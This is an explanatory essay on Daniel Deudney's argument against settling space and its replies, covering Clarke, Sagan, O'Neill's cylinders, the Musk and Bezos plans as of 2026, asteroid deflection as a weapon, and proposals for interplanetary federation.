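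Clarke also expected the view from space to change people's loyalties. In *The Exploration of Space* (1951), he doubted that extreme nationalism could long survive once people had seen the Earth as a small globe against the stars. Deudney calls this hope Whole Earth Identity. Extreme nationalism still exists, although people have had pictures of the Earth from space since the 1960s. According to The New Atlantis, Deudney seems to regret that a "one earth" outlook has not developed as strongly as environmentalists once hoped.

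Clarke was more hopeful about space settlement than Deudney is. He called the colonisation of space the only form of "conquest and empire" compatible with civilisation. Deudney expects the harsh conditions there to produce harsh government, but Clarke thought settlers would have to fight their surroundings instead of each other, and that once they were used to cooperating they would find it hard to stop.

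But Clarke's support was conditional. In a 1946 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, a club of spaceflight enthusiasts, he attacked an American pamphlet that called for the United States to take possession of the Moon. If many advocates thought that way, he said, humanity's "quarantine" on Earth would have to last a few more centuries. If imperialism survived into the space age, every enthusiast had a duty to "hamper and delay" interplanetary travel. More than seventy years later, Deudney arrived at a delay of about the same length. In 1948 the novelist Olaf Stapledon warned the same society that the Cold War would probably spread to Mars.

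*The Province of All Mankind* recounts these lectures in detail. They count against Deudney's complaint that space advocates leave their political assumptions unexamined, since some of the best-known advocates in Britain examined theirs in the 1940s. Deudney could fairly reply that they mostly reached hopeful answers, and that later advocates stayed hopeful but no longer raised the doubts.

Sagan is closer to Deudney. In the passage of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that contains "Visit yes, settle not yet", he also wrote that our species has nowhere else to migrate "at least in the near future", and that "for the moment" the Earth is where we make our stand. But he argued in the same book that any civilisation that lasts must eventually take to space, because sooner or later something will hit its planet. He therefore accepted the survival argument for settlement and objected to rushing it. Deudney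 can cite both men in support of his short-term program, but neither would have agreed that settling space is a suicide cult.

### The asteroid that someone could aim

Sagan's reason for going into space leads to the hardest problem in the planetary security program. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and even a small one carries a great deal of energy. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across, with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, has a mass of about 1.6 billion kilograms. At 20 kilometres per second its energy is:

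E = ½mv² = ½ × (1.6 × 10⁹ kg) × (2 × 10⁴ m/s)² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ joules

An asteroid 100 metres across would strike with the energy of roughly 75 megatons of TNT, or about 5,000 Hiroshima bombs. It would destroy a large city and much of the surrounding area but would not end civilisation. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid one kilometre across would strike with a thousand times as much energy.

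Preventing an asteroid collision takes little force if people act early. Changing an asteroid's speed by two centimetres per second will move it about 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth, over ten years, though the exact distance depends on the orbit and the direction of the push. In 2022 NASA demonstrated the method by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, which measurably changed its orbit.

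The same push could make a passing asteroid hit the Earth. If a state could shift asteroids by ten times the Earth's radius, it could redirect any that was going to pass within that distance. A disc ten times as wide as the Earth has a hundred times the area, so for every asteroid on course to hit, about a hundred of the same size would pass close enough to redirect. The state would therefore have many more chances to attack than to defend.

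Attacking is harder than those numbers suggest. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss the Earth, while an attacker has to hit a particular country and avoid everyone else. The asteroid would also take years to arrive, astronomers would see it coming, and any other state with the same equipment could deflect it. That is a reason to spread the ability among several states, because if only one state had it, no other state could deflect an asteroid it sent.

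According to a review in The New Atlantis, Sagan thought nobody should develop the technology for diverting asteroids until a world government existed. Deudney would let "an international consortium of spacefaring states" develop it now, under the rule "do together, never alone". The reviewer prefers Deudney's answer, because a world government could use asteroids to punish anyone who disobeyed it. A consortium might also abuse its power, or a faction might seize control of it, but the reviewer expects disagreements among its members to make an attack less likely.

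Those quarrels would also slow the defence against an asteroid. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that merely reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty, after American officials had accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. A consortium that included Russia and the United States would have to agree on where to push an asteroid, and a push that fails halfway moves the point of impact from one country to another. With decades of warning, they might agree in time. Sagan's condition is worse in this respect, since an asteroid may hit before a world government exists.

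### Stronger treaties and a pause of centuries

Deudney wants states to strengthen the Outer Space Treaty and extend the program of monitoring, science and cooperation. He also wants them to give up colonising Mars and the asteroids and building very large structures in space.

The reviewer in The New Atlantis uses those structures to show why such caution could rule out almost anything. If governments failed to control global warming and the last hope was to cool the Earth with equipment in space, having given up that technology would look like a terrible mistake. If a comet arrived too fast for anyone to deflect, a colony on Mars might be all that survived. Giving up a risky technology can itself create a risk, so people cannot use a rule against creating risks to decide what to do.

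The comet is the weaker example because a colony could save humanity only if it could live without supplies from Earth, and no colony founded soon could do that for a long time. The example of the cooling equipment is harder for Deudney to answer. He would let a consortium develop asteroid deflection, even though it could also serve as a weapon, because the natural danger is serious. He would need to explain why a consortium could not be trusted with a sunshade on the same terms.

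Fenwick asks who would keep humanity on Earth. Governments and companies that want to settle space will not all agree to stop, so the pause would need some power to coerce them, and Deudney says too little about that power. This is awkward for him because one of his objections to settlement is that it could push a world government towards tyranny. Fenwick adds that Deudney accuses space enthusiasts of having goals so grand that they might justify any means, but the goal of preventing human extinction could justify extreme oppression in the same way.

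Enforcement might need less force than this suggests. Nobody can launch a large rocket in secret, and a young colony would depend on regular shipments from Earth, so inspectors could watch a few dozen launch sites and leave ordinary people alone. But the rockets that would carry settlers can also carry the telescopes and weather satellites Deudney wants to keep. Inspectors would have to judge what each flight was for, and keep doing so for centuries, through changes of government in every spacefaring country.

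It is also unclear how long the pause should last. Fenwick thought Deudney came close to endorsing staying on Earth forever. Crawford worried that the word "relinquish" implied the same, but Deudney told him in April 2022 that he had not meant forever. On Crawford's reading, the pause gives humanity time to deal with its other existential risks first. But Crawford fears that the chance to gain a foothold in the solar system may not last that long, in which case the pause would become permanent.

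## From O'Neill's space colonies to Musk and Bezos, 1970s to 2026

Sagan wanted people to put off settling other worlds. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, thought they could start settling space at once by building colonies in space itself instead of on other worlds. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) promised "pleasant, self-sufficient dwelling places in space" within two decades. Half a century later nobody has built one, but Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, two of the richest men alive, own rocket companies and want to settle space. Bezos wants colonies like those O'Neill proposed, while Musk wants a city on Mars.

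### O'Neill's cylinders

The British scientist J. D. Bernal had a similar idea in 1929. He imagined globes ten miles across that would each house twenty or thirty thousand people, run on sunlight and use materials from nearby asteroids. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *The Tragedy of Spaceship Earth*, he thought that running one would be much like running a submarine, and that the Earth could return to a more natural state once most people had left. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal called the first stages of this kind of forecasting "almost a business of mathematics". Deudney criticizes space advocates largely for doing such calculations while neglecting the politics.

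O'Neill did a great deal of mathematics. One of his colonies, pictured in an anthology edited by Stewart Brand, was a cylinder 6.2 miles long and 1.25 miles across for a million people. The largest, in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Space Colonies Could Benefit Earth*, were up to 20 miles long and 4 miles across. People would live on the inside of the wall, and the cylinder's spin would press them against it as gravity presses people to the ground. The time for one turn is

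T = 2π√(r/g)

where r is the cylinder's radius and g is the strength of gravity on Earth. The smaller cylinder would have to turn about once every 64 seconds, and the largest once in just under two minutes. Mirrors would bring in sunlight. The million people would not have much room, since the curved wall of their cylinder covers only about 24 square miles, and part of that would be windows.

Launching so much material from Earth by rocket would have been too expensive, so O'Neill planned to get it from the Moon. The Futurist (1976) describes the plan for the first colony, Island One. Some 2,000 workers would assemble it at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where objects stay in place relative to the Earth and the Moon. Another 200 people on the Moon would supply 98 percent of the raw materials. Their mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher, would send 500,000 tons to L5 in six years while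 running a quarter of the time, or about ten kilograms per second of operation. By then O'Neill had turned to a smaller design for 10,000 people, called the "Bernal Sphere", with better shielding against cosmic rays. The colonists would pay for the colony by building satellites that collected solar power for the Earth.

O'Neill was answering the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had warned that population and industry would overrun a finite planet. He told Davis in a 1979 Omni interview that, on the Club's view, people would have to give up hopes of greater individual freedom and accept a much more regulated life. O'Neill (1976) denied that humanity's resources are "just those of our planet". With the Sun's energy and the Moon's minerals, he thought, people could be rich without rationing, and many small colonies could each try a different way of living. The Public Domain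 Review's *Space Colony Art from the 1970s* quotes his forecast that nearly all industry could leave the Earth within a century. The settlement of America had robbed and harmed people, but O'Neill thought people could do all this in space "without robbing or harming anyone", a phrase reprinted in *In His Own Words*.

Emigration alone would do little to relieve the Earth. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so holding it steady would mean launching some 190,000 people every day. The relief would have to come from moving factories and power stations into space. O'Neill's schedule also assumed that a modified space shuttle would fly cheaply and often, but the shuttle did neither.

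### What Bezos and Musk want

Bezos, the founder of Amazon, studied at Princeton while O'Neill taught there. According to Viewpoint Magazine, the future he wants from his company Blue Origin is O'Neill's, with giant rotating cylinders that contain forests, animals and copies of famous buildings. They would use solar power and minerals from space to take pressure off the Earth, and "a trillion" people would eventually live in them. That is 125 times the present population. If humanity grew by 2 percent a year, as it did around 1970, it would reach a trillion in less than 250 years and would then face the question of limits to growth again.

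Musk's plan is closer to that of von Braun, who proposed using reusable rockets to carry the parts for a fleet of ships into orbit, then sending the fleet to Mars. It also resembles the work of Robert Zubrin, an American engineer who argued in the 1990s that explorers should use the Martian atmosphere to make fuel for their return. Musk joined Zubrin's Mars Society in 2001, the year before he founded SpaceX, and SpaceX's Starship burns methane and oxygen, which a crew could make on Mars. He has kept little of von Braun's military argument. FOX 5 New York's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon* (2026) quotes a post in which he says SpaceX's mission is to "extend consciousness and life as we know it to the stars".

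Deudney objects to both plans, but not to a few explorers. Bowen writes that Deudney does not fear a small base on Mars but "is afraid of what it might become".

### The two companies in late 2026

Musk used to say that five uncrewed Starships would leave for Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. In February 2026 he put the Moon first, because a city there might take less than ten years to build and one on Mars more than twenty. Reuters' *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the overriding priority is securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster". By December he hoped for a first uncrewed landing on Mars in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

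Starship has made more progress than the city. AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reported that the rocket first reached orbit on 28 September and released a batch of satellites, though SpaceX ended the flight early for safety. Barker (2026), in *SpaceX Starship on track to land at Texas base*, described how the booster exploded on splashdown during the next flight, in November. On the same flight, the launch tower caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time. Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*, reports that the next version will be 40 percent longer. But Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, judged in October that Starship still had to demonstrate major abilities before it could carry out the planned missions to the Moon and Mars.

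SpaceX has tied a share award for Musk to a Mars colony. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), the board granted him a billion shares in January, and to receive them all he must raise the company's value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Fortune (2026) valued the award at $165 billion in June and noted that SpaceX had given investors no date for the colony, because it depends on unproven technologies.

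Blue Origin is further behind. An explosion in May damaged the launch site of its large rocket, New Glenn, and the company now aims to fly it again in January, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). Amazon nonetheless ordered 120 New Glenn launches in December for its internet satellites, Wall reported in *Rocket megadeal* (2026). Blue Origin and SpaceX are also building Moon landers for NASA. Customers are therefore paying for satellites and Moon landings, and the rockets that settlers would need are being built whether or not anyone ever pays for a settlement. Globus made a similar point about the whole industry in The Space Review, noting that the space economy was worth $383.5 billion in 2017, while NASA's budget was about $19.6 billion.

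### A backup for humanity

"We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," SpaceX wrote in its investor filing, quoted by Fortune. Globus, who develops this argument most fully, thinks large settlements would turn most threats of human extinction into disasters humanity could survive. The settlers could then return to a ruined Earth and repopulate it with people and any other species they had kept alive.

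Deudney replies that the settlements would themselves endanger the Earth, partly because of gravity. In a text published by the National Space Society, O'Neill described the Earth's surface as the bottom of a gravitational well "4,000 miles deep". He meant that leaving the Earth takes as much energy as climbing 4,000 miles against the gravity we feel on the ground. An object that falls to Earth from far away gains the same amount of energy and hits at escape speed or faster.

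| | Escape speed | Depth of the well | Least energy of a falling object, compared with the same weight of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 4,000 miles | 15 times |
| Mars | 5.0 km/s | 800 miles | 3 times |
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 180 miles | 0.7 times |

O'Neill saw the Earth's deep gravity well as a reason to mine the Moon. It also gives the Moon a military advantage, because people there could throw things at the Earth with far less energy than people on the Earth would need to throw them back. This advantage is limited, because the Earth's atmosphere burns up small objects and a colony that depends on sealed walls is much easier to destroy than a planet. Globus expects this fragility to make settlers careful about provoking anyone.

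He also traces three of Deudney's other dangers (war, weaker treaties and a totalitarian world government) to the threat of asteroid attack. He dismisses that threat because nuclear bombs are better weapons and an asteroid on a useful path might come along only once in several hundred years. He is probably right, but this doesn't help his case much. Deudney's argument requires only some weapon that can do great damage from above, and a hostile colony could have nuclear weapons too.

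A colony could serve as a backup only if it could live without supplies from Earth, but it would also need that independence before it could risk a war with Earth. According to Bloomberg and Fortune, the terms of Musk's award require a large, permanent colony, but such a colony could still depend on Earth for its medicines and computer chips.

Suppose that over some period the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth is p, that an independent colony would survive such a disaster with probability s, and that having colonies adds a chance q of a new disaster that kills everyone everywhere. Colonies then make extinction less likely if

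p × s > q

Nobody knows any of these numbers. Globus is right that Deudney never tries to compare them, but Globus's own case also has a gap. Most of the dangers he lists would leave some people alive on Earth, so p is smaller than the list suggests. A war in which Mars destroyed the Earth would not count towards q, because people would still be living on Mars. The backup would have worked by that standard, but the eight billion people on Earth could reasonably want a better standard.

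### Freedom in a sealed town

O'Neill offered colonies as an escape from a more regulated life. Deudney expects life in the colonies to be more tightly controlled, and Bowen explains why. A few people in each habitat would control the air, water, light and food. Everyone else would have to follow strict rules, as sailors do on a ship, because one person's mistake could kill them all. Someone who fell out with the authorities could not simply leave.

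Zubrin answers that nobody will move to a tyranny, so colonies will have to offer liberty to attract settlers. Crawford doubts that settlers will always have a choice. Even if they do, the argument covers only the people who decide to come. Their children will be born there, and whoever owns the ships will decide whether they can leave.

Globus also disputes Deudney's other reason for expecting despotism, the constant fear of attack. He observes that Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and other totalitarian states were not under much greater threat than Britain, France or Switzerland, and that the two Koreas became very different countries under similar conditions. Korea is a good example, although South Korea spent decades under authoritarian rule before it became a democracy in the late 1980s. It shows that people can gain their freedom while an enemy sits across the border, but it doesn't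 address the question of who controls the air.

Bowen, who rejects much of Deudney's pessimism about extinction, finds tyranny in space "all too plausible". He asks whether billionaires will run their colonies the way they run their factories, and whether company boards on Mars will restrain chief executives any better than boards on Earth do. These questions are relevant to SpaceX, where Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the company sold shares to the public. Fortune reports that he can collect the Mars award only if he is still working for SpaceX when the colony qualifies. None of this makes despotism certain. Submarines and Antarctic bases have strict rules, but their crews go home to free countries. Dissent would be much safer in a colony with several independent air plants, elected managers and a right of passage back to Earth, though the founders would have to provide these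 before anyone needed them.

### Peace and a federation of worlds

O'Neill hoped that nations would build his colonies together and that this would bring the world closer to peace. Deudney expects colonies across the solar system to bring war, because no government would stand above them. He also fears that they would threaten freedom on Earth. In a passage that Crawford quotes, Deudney writes that a world government with no rivals would "not need to mobilize, concentrate, or employ violence capacity against outside threats". Once people settled other worlds, it would become "one of many world governments", and fear of the others could turn a free government into a tyranny.

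Crawford accepts most of this and proposes interplanetary federalism as a remedy. Every colony would belong to a federation from its founding. The federation would handle only matters that concerned all the worlds, guarantee the rights of each colony's citizens, and leave the rest to local governments. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 and has had only one war among them. He says that Hawaii, in the middle of an ocean, might as well be on Mars as far as the federal institutions are concerned. As a modest first step, the United Nations could give its disused Trusteeship Council the job of overseeing space, or set up a world space agency, which the rocket engineer Val Cleaver proposed in 1948.

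Crawford uses Deudney's own idea of "effective distance" to answer the objection that the solar system is too big for one government. Effective distance measures how far apart two places are by how long a message takes to travel between them. By this measure, the solar system is much smaller than the United States was in 1787, when its constitution was written. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

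But a federation also has to move people. In 1787 a traveller went about as fast as a letter, so a judge, a congressman or a regiment could also arrive in weeks. With present rockets, reaching Mars takes six months or more, and the planets line up for the journey only about every 26 months. A federal order for a Martian governor to step down could arrive within half an hour, but if the governor refused, the government could have to wait two years to do anything about it.

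In *Dark Skies*, Deudney dismisses federation as impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford calls the analogy forced in his review of the book. He adds that a world government and the first space colonies would probably develop over roughly the same century, so the colonies could join from the start, which Britain's colonies could never do.

The analogy is better than Crawford allows. From 1872 the telegraph carried messages between London and Australia in hours instead of weeks, and campaigners for an imperial federation thought this made federation possible. The federation never happened, so fast communication was evidently not enough. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand then became independent without fighting Britain, so Deudney's example against federation also counts against his expectation that separate worlds will become enemies. He could answer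 that these countries shared a language, a king and for a long time a navy, while the inhabitants of other planets might eventually not even be the same species as us.

Crawford thinks a world government needs a sense of common identity, and hopes that Whole Earth Identity will help create one. Deudney has called this feeling a kind of "Earth nationalism". It might unite everyone on Earth but exclude people born on Mars.

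Deudney and Crawford reach different conclusions, but their views are closer than they appear. Deudney doubts that people who cannot overcome anarchy on Earth, where conditions are favourable, will do so in space. Crawford thinks that if they overcome it on Earth, they can extend the solution to space. Both therefore want the government to come before the colonies grow powerful. Hardly anyone expects a world federation within the twenty-odd years in which Musk talks of having a city on Mars, so Crawford's plan would also require settlers to wait, or at least to stay few and dependent.

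### Which premises matter

Milligan doubts that the danger would last forever, even without a federation. People who can aim an asteroid can also learn to deflect one, so humanity might pass through a "bottleneck" of high risk, as he thinks it did in the Cold War, and be safer afterwards. That is possible, but people could still die during the bottleneck, and Milligan admits that nobody knows how long it would last.

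His stronger objection is practical. He wishes people had given up nuclear weapons before the weapons became normal, but he cannot see how they could have, and he sees no way to give up space settlement either, even if the danger were ten times greater. He also fears that science would suffer. Research on Venus helped people recognise the greenhouse effect on Earth, and he thinks good planetary science needs the large equipment in space that Deudney would give up. Deudney allows for probes and modest research, so the harm to science depends on how well robots can work without settlements.

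Deudney's case depends on the premises that colonies will grow strong enough to live and fight without the Earth and that no shared authority will restrain them. Much of it would survive without the asteroids, the gravity well or the fragile air supply, each of which only makes a conflict worse. The first premise is far from certain, since a century of plans has produced no colony of any size. The second is better supported, because no such authority yet restrains states on Earth, but Crawford is right that this is a political failure that people might correct. If both premises hold, war is still only a risk. Deudney can fairly argue that even a small risk is reason enough not to build colonies when the loss would be so large, though Globus can make the same argument against staying on Earth.

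The philosopher Ben Bramble also attacks the same promises in *Lunacy: Ten False Promises of the New Space Age* (2026). In *Lunacy*, a review of the book, Foust (2026) says that Bramble gives a chapter to each promise, including the backup and abundance, and wants all new activity in space for some time to be scientific and run jointly by governments. This is stricter than Deudney, who accepts commercial satellites and would let a group of states develop asteroid deflection now, whereas Bramble wants humanity to mature first. Foust calls Bramble's program as unrealistic as a city of a million people on Mars in 25 years. Bramble calls the promises false in his subtitle, while Deudney is most afraid of what will happen if the settlers succeed.
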